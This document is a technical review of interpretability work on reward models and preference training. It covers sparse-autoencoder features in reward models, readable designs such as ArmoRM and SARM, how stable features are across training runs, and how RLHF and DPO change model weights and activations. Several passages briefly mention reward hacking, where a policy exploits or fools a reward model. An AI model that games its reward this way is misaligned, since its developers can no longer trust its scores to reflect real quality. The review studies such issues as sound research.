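| Score gap | 77.7 / 57.5 | 92.8 / 88.8 | 81.1 / 54.5 | 94.5 / 91.9 |
| SAFER features | 71.8 / 91.3 | 94.2 / 90.8 | 75.1 / 90.5 | 96.5 / 90.9 |

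The alteration experiment shows clearly that the pairs selected by features mattered a lot for what the models learned about safety and little for what they learned about chat. Altering pairs selected by score gap damaged both. The removal experiment is less convincing. SAFER's safety scores were higher than random removal's at all five removal rates in both models, but by an average of only a little over 1 point. For one setting, two of the paper's tables give safety scores that differ by about as much, 1.1 points.

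The experiments also leave open whether selecting the pairs requires an SAE. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs directly, which worked far worse. After they altered 5% of the labels based on those scores, safety was still at 91.9% and chat had fallen to 76.8%. This is odd for a selection meant to target safety, and suggests that the baseline was weak. A search for refusals, or a linear probe for safety on the same activations, would have been a stronger baseline. WIMHF, which doesn't use a reward model, also found pairs with a large effect on safety.

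SAFER's selection score compares a feature's activity in preferred and rejected answers, so it would pick up any feature that tracks the labels, including one that later layers ignore. To test whether a feature affects the reward, the researchers multiplied the activation of one refusal-related feature by 5. This raised the scores of 20 preferred answers in safety pairs by 1.04 on average, and those of 20 in chat pairs by 0.02. The result is causal evidence for that one feature. The difference between the two groups was almost guaranteed, however, because the feature is nearly inactive in chat and multiplying a number close to zero by 5 changes little.

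Other researchers intervene on features inside a trained reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses features that respond to formatting, which it finds mainly in the early layers. Without retraining, this made Llama-based reward models more robust on comparisons where formatting and content favour different responses, while their general judgements of content stayed about as good. Other papers, including *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) and *SparseRM* (2025), make SAE features part of the scoring itself.

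### SAEs against simple probes

All of this work assumes that SAE features are better units than those a simpler tool would find. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. They trained probes on either the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B or the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

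To keep the comparison fair, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and picks the one that does best on validation data. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the practitioner's test results. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than without SAE probes. The researchers had expected SAEs to help when data was scarce or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong, but found no meaningful gain in those cases either.

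SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. A feature for mentions of a living room detected them with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature was tied to the English phrase, and a reward model's "I don't know" feature could have the same limitation. Removing it would then leave a penalty on "I'm not sure" or "je ne sais pas" untouched.

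Their test most relevant to the debate about Riggs and Brinkmann looked for flaws in datasets. One SAE feature led the researchers to discover that a grammar dataset labelled many incorrect sentences as correct. Using another, they found that machine-written texts in a second dataset usually ended with a full stop and human ones with a space. They then found the same flaws with ordinary logistic regression, so SAEs were not needed to find them. They still see some advantages in SAEs, since public websites already describe many features and an SAE can separate several properties at once, while a probe gives a single direction. They list Riggs and Brinkmann's work among the few cases in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, but note that each of these cases studies one example and that the baselines vary in rigour.

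In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with baselines in which either the feature directions or the pattern of activations was random. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The causal editing result matters most for reward models. Changing a score by editing a feature shows that the feature's direction affects the score, but not that SAE training found a direction with special meaning, since with thousands of random directions to choose from, some will do nearly as well.

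The same researchers built artificial data from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

### Features that change between training runs

SAEs trained from different random starting weights can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a feature as shared if its directions in the two SAEs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of them, and SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, around 35% of one run's features appeared in none of the others, and many of these had sensible descriptions.

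Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs for gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Riggs and Brinkmann used gated SAEs, while Shi and colleagues used TopK SAEs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to compensate for unstable features activating less often. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

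Unstable features aren't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these features rarely recur individually, but as a group they span much the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, two people can describe the same position on a map with different axes, one using north and east and the other using two diagonals. In an artificial dataset, the researchers placed 20 true features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the plane, but the features they learned there recurred only about a quarter of the time.

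Training on more data makes SAE features more reproducible, up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched those from the full run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full run, so good reconstruction does not show that another run would produce the same features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' setting, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

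### Consequences for reward models

The probing and stability studies used language models, so applying their findings to reward models requires some inference. The results of removal experiments are the most reliable. If subtracting a direction from an activation changes the reward by 1.2 points, that effect holds for that network and text regardless of which SAE supplied the direction. Claims that a reward model has a certain number of features for web addresses, or that a list covers everything it rewards, are much weaker, because another SAE training run could divide the same region into different features.

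Measuring features in groups should be safer than interpreting them one at a time, and SAFER's results fit this view. When Shi and colleagues halved or doubled the dictionary size, altering 5% of the labels still lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to between 65% and 68%, compared with 72% for the original size. They probably did not find the same 32 features each time.

Surface features need more care in reward models than the GPT-2 results suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues measured a feature's importance by its effect on reconstruction and next-word prediction, and a feature for "://" has little effect on either. But the reward model Riggs and Brinkmann studied subtracted points for such a string. An unstable feature can therefore matter to the score, and one SAE run may miss it or split it across several features.

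Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility whenever a study treats individual features as findings. For a reward model, that would mean training a second SAE from a different random start and seeing whether the same properties of the text appear with similar effects on the score. The comparison should include random directions and a direction obtained by averaging activation differences, since Fein and colleagues and Liu and colleagues needed only the latter for their edits. These checks take little additional compute. In Shi and colleagues' project, SAE training and feature extraction took about 15 of roughly 435 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards, and training the reward models took the rest.

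## Reward models built to be readable

An SAE added to a finished reward model leaves part of every score unexplained in its error term. Some developers avoid this by building reward models whose scores are sums of named or inspectable parts.

### ArmoRM's 19 ratings

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, started from an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters. They froze the network and replaced its single reward direction with 19 directions, each of which predicts one rating, such as helpfulness, honesty or code readability. The ratings come from eight public datasets and hold information that preference pairs lose, since a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gets the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Only the last layer was new, so the researchers could fit it by linear regression on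 a CPU.

A small network called the gate then combines the ratings. It reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, and produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1:

r(x, y) = g_1(x) · r_1(x, y) + … + g_19(x) · r_19(x, y)

The researchers trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and left everything else frozen.

In this invented example with three ratings, two answers discuss which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. Answer A gives full details, and answer B mostly warns of the danger. One prompt is a chemistry homework question, and the other comes from someone who wants to hurt a neighbour.

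| | Answer A | Answer B | Weight for the homework prompt | Weight for the neighbour prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Score of A | | | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Score of B | | | 0.62 | 0.80 |

For the homework prompt, A scores 0.18 higher than B. Helpfulness adds 0.20 to the gap, correctness adds 0.04 and safety subtracts 0.06. For the neighbour prompt, safety alone shifts the gap by 0.42 in B's favour, and B scores 0.33 higher than A. The example keeps the ratings fixed to isolate the gate's effect, but in ArmoRM the ratings also depend on the prompt.

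For any given prompt, the gate's weights are fixed, so the 19 directions combine into one. ArmoRM is therefore an ordinary reward model, except that its reward direction changes with the prompt and comes with a list of the ratings that make it up. Each rating is as opaque as any reward direction, because it is a dot product with 4,096 unnamed numbers. The gate's weights are visible, but they come from a network with three hidden layers, and nothing explains why a prompt gets the weights it does.

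Making ArmoRM readable did not reduce its overall accuracy. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built from and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. It gained most on difficult chat and reasoning, but lost 2.5 points on easy chat. The source of the overall gain is unclear because Wang and colleagues did not compare the gate with fixed weights, and the gate was also trained on about a million preference pairs.

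Ratings on many scales are expensive to collect. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) reduces the expense by collecting only the concept labels expected to be most informative. SARM and SparseRM use no ratings.

### SARM's one weight per feature

SARM, introduced in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, uses SAE features as the terms of the sum. The researchers first trained a TopK SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using about a billion tokens of web text. As in SAFER, they used the activation at the end of each sentence.

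They then cut off every layer above the middle one and attached the SAE's encoder, the half that turns an activation into feature values. The decoder, which would rebuild the activation, plays no part in the score. A new last layer has one weight per feature:

r(x, y) = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + …

Finally, they trained the model on 80,000 public preference pairs with the usual loss. They kept the encoder frozen and updated the weights w and the language-model layers below the encoder. The score depends only on the feature values, so it has no error term.

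The table gives scores on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, with two variants of SARM that the researchers trained for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, from half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | undisclosed | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| SARM with an SAE trained on every token | 4.3 billion | 71.5 |
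| SARM with a random encoder | 4.3 billion | 68.4 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5 |
| SARM, from half of a 3-billion-parameter Llama | 2.0 billion | 62.5 |

SARM scores 1.8 points higher than the Skywork model, and about 1.3 of those points come from one of the benchmark's six parts, which uses questions with several equally good answers. A cleaner test of whether readability reduces accuracy would put an ordinary reward direction on the same half-network and train it on the same pairs, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. Pretraining the encoder clearly helps, but the model outscored ArmoRM even with a random encoder, so a good benchmark score is little evidence that the features mean anything.

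To show that users can adjust the model, the researchers found the feature most associated with preferred answers in a separate safety dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, the scores of preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while the scores of all other answers, taken together, barely changed.

As with SAFER's refusal feature, part of this result is guaranteed, because changing a weight must move the score of any answer in which the feature is active. The experiment does show that the feature's link with safe answers holds on a new dataset. But the comparison group mixes rejected answers to safety prompts with answers to every other kind of prompt, so a rise in the rejected answers' scores could go unnoticed. The paper reports how the scores shifted but not whether the model then picked the safer answer more often.

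### SparseRM and small datasets

*SparseRM* is designed for developers with few labels and little compute. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses SAEs that other groups have already published. The researchers count how often each SAE feature is active in preferred and in rejected answers. They keep the 128 features that lean most towards preferred answers and the 128 that lean most towards rejected ones. A small network then computes the score from the dot products of the answer's activation with the directions of these 256 features.

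With Gemma 2 9B and only 1,000 training pairs per task, SparseRM was more accurate than all four competing reward models on truthfulness and more accurate than most of them on two safety tasks. It trained 0.13 million parameters, while the competitors trained between 39 and 108 million. The researchers also varied what went into the small network, with these accuracies in percent:

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
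|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Dot products with SAE directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of the selected SAE features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

Random directions give accuracy within 3 points of the SAE's directions, much as in the random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the language model's activations, not from the choice of directions. The last row uses the most readable input, in which only the features active in an answer have values above zero. Its accuracy is about 2 points lower than with the whole activation.

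SparseRM loses some of that readability. A dot product with a direction is almost never exactly zero, so all 256 inputs affect every answer's score, and the small network can combine them in ways that a list of weights wouldn't show.

### A transparent sum and meaningful terms

Two claims about readable reward models need separate evidence. The first is that the score is exactly the sum of its listed terms, which is true by construction for ArmoRM and SARM but false for SparseRM. The second is that each term measures the quality it is named for, which no architecture can guarantee. If ArmoRM's helpfulness rating responded mainly to length, the 19 terms would still add up to the score, but they would mislead anyone reading them.

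Wang and colleagues found that most of their ratings correlated strongly with the rating for verbosity. They therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, chosen so that the adjusted rating has zero rank correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset. Length can still matter for particular kinds of prompt, because opposite effects in different parts of the dataset can cancel out. The subtraction also changes what the labels mean, since "helpfulness" now refers to the helpfulness rating minus a multiple of the verbosity rating.

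The original labels came from different judges. About 200 people in the United States rated one dataset, and GPT-4 rated another under different guidelines, so ArmoRM has two terms for helpfulness. Language models supplied the ratings for at least 10 of the 19 terms. The paper doesn't report how well each term predicts ratings of new answers, which would be the simplest check.

SARM's labels have weaker support. GPT-4o read texts in which a feature was active, described what they had in common and rated how consistent they were. Nobody tested whether the description predicted the feature's activity in other texts, as WIMHF does. The published examples show why this test is needed. A feature labelled "Ethical considerations" has a positive weight, but one of its three example texts is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," so SARM might be rewarding a polite closing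 line. A feature labelled "Profanity" is active for the sentence "I made a decision to stop cussing." The extended version of *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* uses the same sentence about reusable code to illustrate both a programming feature and a general-advice feature.

Overlap between features makes their weights harder to interpret. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that SAE features trained on preference data were strongly correlated and received nearly identical descriptions, and that the features found by Movva and colleagues were difficult to replicate. If two overlapping features have weights of +3 and −2, either weight alone misrepresents how the model treats the property they share. A feature's label can also be plausible but wrong. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), features that seemed to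 mark good reasoning mostly tracked whether the solution was complete.

Reward training could also change what a feature responds to. SARM freezes its encoder but trains the layers that feed it, which pushes those layers to activate whichever features help separate preferred answers from rejected ones. The researchers labeled the features after this training, so the labels at least describe the finished model. But each feature may no longer have the single clear meaning it had in the original language model, which was the reason for using an SAE. Comparing which features activate on the same texts before and after reward training would measure the change. ArmoRM and SparseRM avoid this problem because their language models stay frozen while the readable part is fitted.

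Even with perfect labels, a SARM score takes a long time to read. The larger model has 65,536 features and keeps 192 active for each answer, so the difference between two answers' scores can involve up to 384 terms. The paper and its extended version describe about a dozen features. The model could probably be made easier to read with little loss in performance, since cutting the number of active features in the smaller SARM from 144 to 48 lowered its performance only from 62.5 to 62.0.

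Counterfactual rewriting would test the labels directly. Researchers could rewrite answers to change only their helpfulness, then check whether only the helpfulness term changes. None of the papers on ArmoRM, SARM and SparseRM does this.

*SteerRM* points out that SARM and SparseRM need retraining or a changed architecture, so neither explains a reward model that a developer has already used. *IR³* (2026) instead reconstructs a reward function, then trains an SAE on the activations with a loss that also preserves the reward, and lists each feature's contribution in a scorecard. The reconstruction adds another possible source of error.

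### Training policies on readable reward models

Readable reward models are supposed to be harder to hack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They argue that a policy can't raise its reward by exploiting one quality if the score also depends on several others. They built their reward model from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and trained an ordinary reward direction and a set of rating directions together on the same network.

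Two experiments used prompts from a different dataset than the reward model's training data, and a separate 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, to check for hacking. One used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, to train a policy. The other used the reward model to pick the highest-reward answer from up to 405 per prompt.

The jointly trained model produced clearly higher gold scores than every competing reward model in both experiments. Averaging an ordinary reward model with a separately trained rating model worked less well. It raised gold scores steadily during PPO, but did worse than the ordinary reward model alone when selecting among many answers. The researchers attribute the worse result to the weak rating model.

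However, the jointly trained model did about as well when the researchers ignored its ratings and used only the ordinary reward direction. The benefit seems to come from learning to predict the ratings, which changed the shared network, and not from the readable score. The evidence for less reward hacking is limited to one small policy model. The gold model is also a reward model, so it may share some biases with the ones under test.

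*SparseRM* also trains a policy, but uses its reward model to filter the training data. The policy wrote a better and a worse answer to each prompt, SparseRM discarded the pairs in which it scored the supposedly worse answer higher, and DPO trained the policy on the rest. With Gemma 2 9B, the final policy favoured the preferred answer in 79.9% of SafeRLHF test pairs, compared with 78.1% without filtering and 78.7% when a reward model that used the whole activation did the filtering. These differences are small. The test also compares the probabilities that the policy assigns to existing answers, not the text it generates, so it can't show whether the policy learned to write answers that fool SparseRM.

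## How preference training changes a language model's weights and activations

Chatbot users interact with the policy, not the reward model used to train it. When developers also release the base model, researchers can compare it directly with the policy, because both have the same architecture and the policy's training began from the base model's weights. They can subtract one set of weights from the other, or run both models on the same text and compare the activations. Neither comparison tests whether a difference affects the output. To test that, researchers can copy activations from the policy into the base model and see whether the new behaviour appears.

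### A demonstration on GPT-2

In 2023 Curt Tigges published a worked example on EleutherAI's blog. He took a version of GPT-2 that wrote film reviews and used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to make the reviews negative. The reward came from a sentiment classifier, not from a model of human preferences. He then gave the base and trained models the prompt "This movie was really" and compared the logits of "bad" and "good", which are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The logit of "bad" minus the logit of "good" rose from −0.09 to 2.02, so "bad" went from slightly less likely than "good" to about 7.5 times as likely.

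Tigges then looked for the parts responsible. This GPT-2 has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, each with 12 attention heads that independently gather information from other tokens. Heads 4 and 9 in layer 10 contributed quite differently in the two models. When he copied both heads' activations from the trained model into the base model, the base model's answer changed from "good" to "bad".

The flip is a weak test because the base model was already almost undecided, so recovering about 4% of the shift would have changed its answer. Tigges does not report how much of the shift the two heads recovered, and he acknowledges that he had not fully reproduced the trained network's behaviour. Other parts of the network also mattered. The feed-forward block of layer 10 had by far the largest direct influence on the difference, and when he patched heads one at a time, those in layer 11 had the biggest effects.

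The training setup also explains part of the localisation, because the training software by default changed only the last two layers. Patching the residual stream made the base model more negative at only one point, the last token's input to layer 11. Layers 0 to 9 are identical in the two networks, so the input to layer 11 is the first point Tigges patched where the residual streams can differ. The network also predicts the next word at the last token, so almost any change in behaviour would have shown up there. These results all come from a single prompt. Tigges offered the example as a starting point, with code that others could run, and later studies use the same basic method of patching from the trained network into the base model.

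### Counting the weights that change

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, even when every layer is trained, and leaves the rest the same within a numerical tolerance. The finding covers seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO, and models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The changes were spread over the whole network, with 60% to 90% of the weights in each layer unchanged. Two training runs on the same model with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

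Rounding could explain much of this. Developers usually store language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. If training moves such a weight by 0.00005, the saved file still contains the old value, and anyone comparing the files from before and after training will count the weight as unchanged. Near 0.0002, neighbouring values are only about 0.000001 apart, so the same movement shows up in the comparison.

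Rounding would also explain several details of the results. Balashov found that normalisation weights hardly ever changed. These weights typically start at 1, where neighbouring representable values are 0.004 to 0.008 apart, so even fairly large changes would disappear. Very small weights would show a change whatever the seed, which would push the overlap between runs above chance. Supervised finetuning usually takes larger steps than reinforcement learning, so rounding would hide fewer of its changes, and Balashov did find its updates denser. Many training programs keep a second copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers, and comparing those copies from before and after training would show how much of the sparsity remains.

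Balashov's explanation is that a policy needs only small adjustments because it learns mostly from text close to what it already writes. Changing the KL penalty or removing the limit on gradient size had little effect on the share of weights that changed. His explanation is compatible with the rounding objection, since rounding hides small adjustments.

He then repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models performed as well as the originals, or slightly better, and over 99.9% of their weights matched. Most of those matches are automatic, because the frozen weights kept their starting values in both runs. The performance result is more informative because it suggests that whatever happened to the other weights contributed little to behaviour, a conclusion that rounding doesn't undermine.

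The paper's findings need independent confirmation. It wrongly expands GRPO as "Gated PPO", and its account of supervised finetuning is inconsistent. According to the text, about 10% of the weights change, but according to a figure caption, only 5% to 15% stay the same. Mukherjee and colleagues had reported small subnetworks two months earlier, in a paper with almost the same title.

### The shape of a weight update

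A count of changed weights doesn't reveal what the change does. Singular value decomposition gets a little closer, by writing the change in a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction v in the input and writes along one direction u in the output. The singular value σ is the part's strength, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. The rank of the update is the number of parts with nonzero strength.

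Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, decomposed updates from DPO and GRPO in 12 settings with Qwen and Llama models. They trained with low-rank adaptation, which in their set-up allowed at most 64 parts per matrix. To measure how concentrated an update was, they used the effective rank:

effective rank = exp( −Σ p_i log p_i ), where p_i = σ_i / (sum of all σ)

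Four equally strong parts have an effective rank of 4. Four parts with strengths of 97, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective rank of about 1.2, although their ordinary rank is still 4.

In the main run, on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the typical effective rank was 43.6 after 31 training steps, 41.5 after 93, 42.6 after 217 and 42.0 after 837. The maximum is 64, so the update stayed spread over many directions, and its rank varied by only about two points during training. The researchers describe a compact "head" of strong parts that forms early and a "tail" of weak parts that never disappears, but "compact" seems too strong a word for a rank of about 42.

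Their better evidence comes from splitting updates into parts. They trained one model with DPO on tasks that mostly needed a short, direct computation, and a second on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning. They then split each update into its 16 strongest parts and the weaker remainder, and added each piece separately to the base model. The strong parts produced most of the visible change, and a model with only the weak parts behaved much like the base model. When they combined the strong parts from one run with the weak parts from the other, the result behaved like the model from the run that supplied the strong parts.

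These results are less surprising because the strong parts are, by definition, the larger share of the update. Scaling the weak parts up to the same total size would show whether their directions matter less or they are just smaller. Size doesn't explain the training experiments as easily. When the researchers removed the weak parts after every training step, the model learned something but performed far worse than a fully trained one, especially on tasks unlike the training data. So the weak parts seem to help during training, even though they do little by themselves afterwards.

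This does not necessarily conflict with Balashov, who found that the average update had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. The low-rank adapters could not have produced such an update, and ordinary rank counts every independent direction, however weak. Rounding can also raise the rank by erasing small entries. For example, a two-by-two update with 1 in every position has rank 1, but changing one entry to 0 makes it rank 2. An update could therefore have a few dominant directions and still have nearly full rank in the saved file.

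### Copying activations between Llama models

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, applied Tigges's approach to a more realistic model and to more than one prompt. He compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B on 80 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each pair he computed

log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer)

and measured how this changed when he replaced one layer's activations in the base model with those from the Instruct model. The gain was largest in the middle of the network, around layer 8 of 16, with little effect in the early and late layers. Replacing activations with random noise or with the base model's own had almost no effect, and neither did patching in the opposite direction. He concludes that preference training works through a few middle layers and a few directions.

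The comparison can't isolate the effects of preference training because developers make Instruct models in several stages, including supervised finetuning on example answers. Chaudhury describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised finetuning, but one of his figures labels it a DPO model.

The peak at layer 8 also doesn't show that the change is in layer 8. He replaces a layer's hidden states, which normally means the whole residual stream at that depth, so the copied activations include the effects of all the Instruct model's earlier layers. The small effect in the late layers is odd too. Only the normalisation and the vocabulary layer come after the last layer, so copying the Instruct model's residual stream there should give the base model nearly the same output as the Instruct model. If that hardly changes the measure, the Instruct model hardly favours the preferred answers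 more than the base model does. The gain in the middle layers would then come from mixing the two networks, and neither would show it alone.

His test of how many directions matter raises the same doubt about the measure. He rebuilt the Instruct model's activations from four directions and patched these in. The mean was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. Four directions can't hold much information about what a text says. If losing the rest barely changes the measure, it may be responding to something crude, such as a difference in length between the two answers, since the log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. The noise control is some evidence against this, because noise should do similar damage. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how much variance the four directions retain, about 15% in the text and 98.6% in a table.

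A second analysis used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the gain from how far each layer's activations had moved. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, which Chaudhury takes as confirmation. But the coefficient is negative (−0.18), so pairs whose activations moved further at layer 8 had smaller gains.

### Edge attribution in mathematics models

Patching one layer at a time reveals little about the connections between blocks. Each block reads from the residual stream, so every earlier block has a connection, or edge, to every later one. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) estimates the strength of all these edges in four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after further training. It uses attribution patching, which here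 multiplies the earlier block's output by the gradient at the later block's input.

The researchers computed the gradient of a loss that measured how improbable each model's own solution to a mathematics problem was under that model. They kept only problems that both models in a pair had solved, with solutions of similar length, and analysed the opening part of each solution.

The table gives results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The excerpts cover half the average solution length, except for the distilled Qwen pair, where memory limits required shorter excerpts. Entropy is higher when edge strengths are more varied, and kurtosis is higher when a few edges are far stronger than the rest.

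| Starting model | Further training | Average strength (× 10⁻⁴) | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 5.76 → 6.52 | 0.14 → 0.32 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral | PPO | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.17 → 0.27 | 316 → 218 |
| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | 6.71 → 7.72 | 0.16 → 0.26 | 766 → 560 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 4.94 → 4.90 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 781 → 673 |

After PPO or GRPO, the average edge was 13% to 20% stronger, and strength was less concentrated in a few edges. After DPO, the average strength hardly changed. The pattern was similar on two other sets of problems, with exceptions mainly for the shortest excerpts. The researchers suggest that PPO and GRPO train on fresh answers from the policy, which uses more of the network, whereas DPO learns from stored pairs. They also varied how random the policy's answers were during training and report that the results fit this explanation.

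The study can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the starting model, because it uses DPO in only one pair, which starts from Qwen2.5, and tests no other algorithm on that model. GRPO might also have had a weak effect on Qwen2.5.

A change in the model's confidence rescales all the edges in this measure at once, even if the connections work as before. If a model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1, which is −0.1 at p = 0.9 and −0.01 at p = 0.99. The researchers didn't confirm the estimates by removing edges. All the models were also specialised for mathematics, and Zhang, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for open-ended tasks, where preference reward models matter most.

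### Six algorithms on the same three models

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* has a better design for comparing algorithms because it applies each of six algorithms to the same three starting models. The algorithms are PPO, GRPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO. SimPO resembles DPO but needs no base model during training, ORPO adds a preference term to supervised finetuning, and KTO learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad. The starting models have 3 to 4 billion parameters and were already instruction-tuned, so the study measures the effect of a further round of preference training, not the first.

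The researchers compared how well a probe at each layer could tell preferred from rejected answers before and after training. They also had GPT-5.4-mini grade the models' answers on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning. The table shows both results.

| Algorithm | Preference probe | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
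| PPO | about the same | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | about the same | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| KTO | better | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| GRPO | better | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| DPO | worse on Llama and Qwen | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| ORPO | worse on Llama and Qwen | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Apart from the two collapses under ORPO, the probe results don't track the quality of the answers. Probes worked best on the KTO models, but those models scored slightly lower on MT-Bench than the starting models. DPO made preferences harder to read from the activations of Llama and Qwen, yet both models scored a little higher. With 80 graded turns per model, differences of 0.1 mean little. A probe measures how neatly the activations separate two kinds of text, and a model can write better answers without that separation improving.

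SimPO's results contradict the paper's explanation for the pattern. The paper attributes the weaker probes to objectives that treat each preference pair as a stand-alone classification problem, and it groups SimPO with PPO as a method that improves the policy iteratively. But like DPO, SimPO learns from fixed pairs, and in this study both used the same version of the dataset. If fixed pairs were the cause, SimPO should have weakened the probes too.

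The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder on each starting model and followed one strongly active feature through all six kinds of training. Under ORPO, the feature became much less active in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3. ORPO had badly damaged only those two models, so the drop may reflect general damage rather than anything specific to preferences. The researchers trained the autoencoders on only 200,000 tokens, whereas Ghosh and colleagues still found hardly any reproducible features after 5 million. The paper also lists features numbered 6910, 10154 and 15132 but describes a dictionary of 4,096 entries, so some detail of the set-up must be wrong.

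### Crosscoders and false new features

Comparing features across two models is difficult with ordinary sparse autoencoders. Two autoencoders trained on the same model already learn different features, as Paulo and Belrose showed, so training one per model would mix the effect of preference training with the accidents of autoencoder training. Researchers at Anthropic proposed a remedy in 2024, the crosscoder, which learns a single set of features for both models. Both networks read the same text, and the crosscoder reconstructs the two activations from the same feature values z:

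h_base ≈ z_1 d_1,base + z_2 d_2,base + …

h_trained ≈ z_1 d_1,trained + z_2 d_2,trained + …

Every feature has one direction per model, and comparing these shows what happened to it. If both have similar length and orientation, the models share the feature. A different orientation suggests that training rotated it. If the base model's direction has shrunk to nothing, the feature looks new, and if the trained model's has, training seems to have deleted it. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* measures the balance as

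ρ = |d_trained| / ( |d_base| + |d_trained| )

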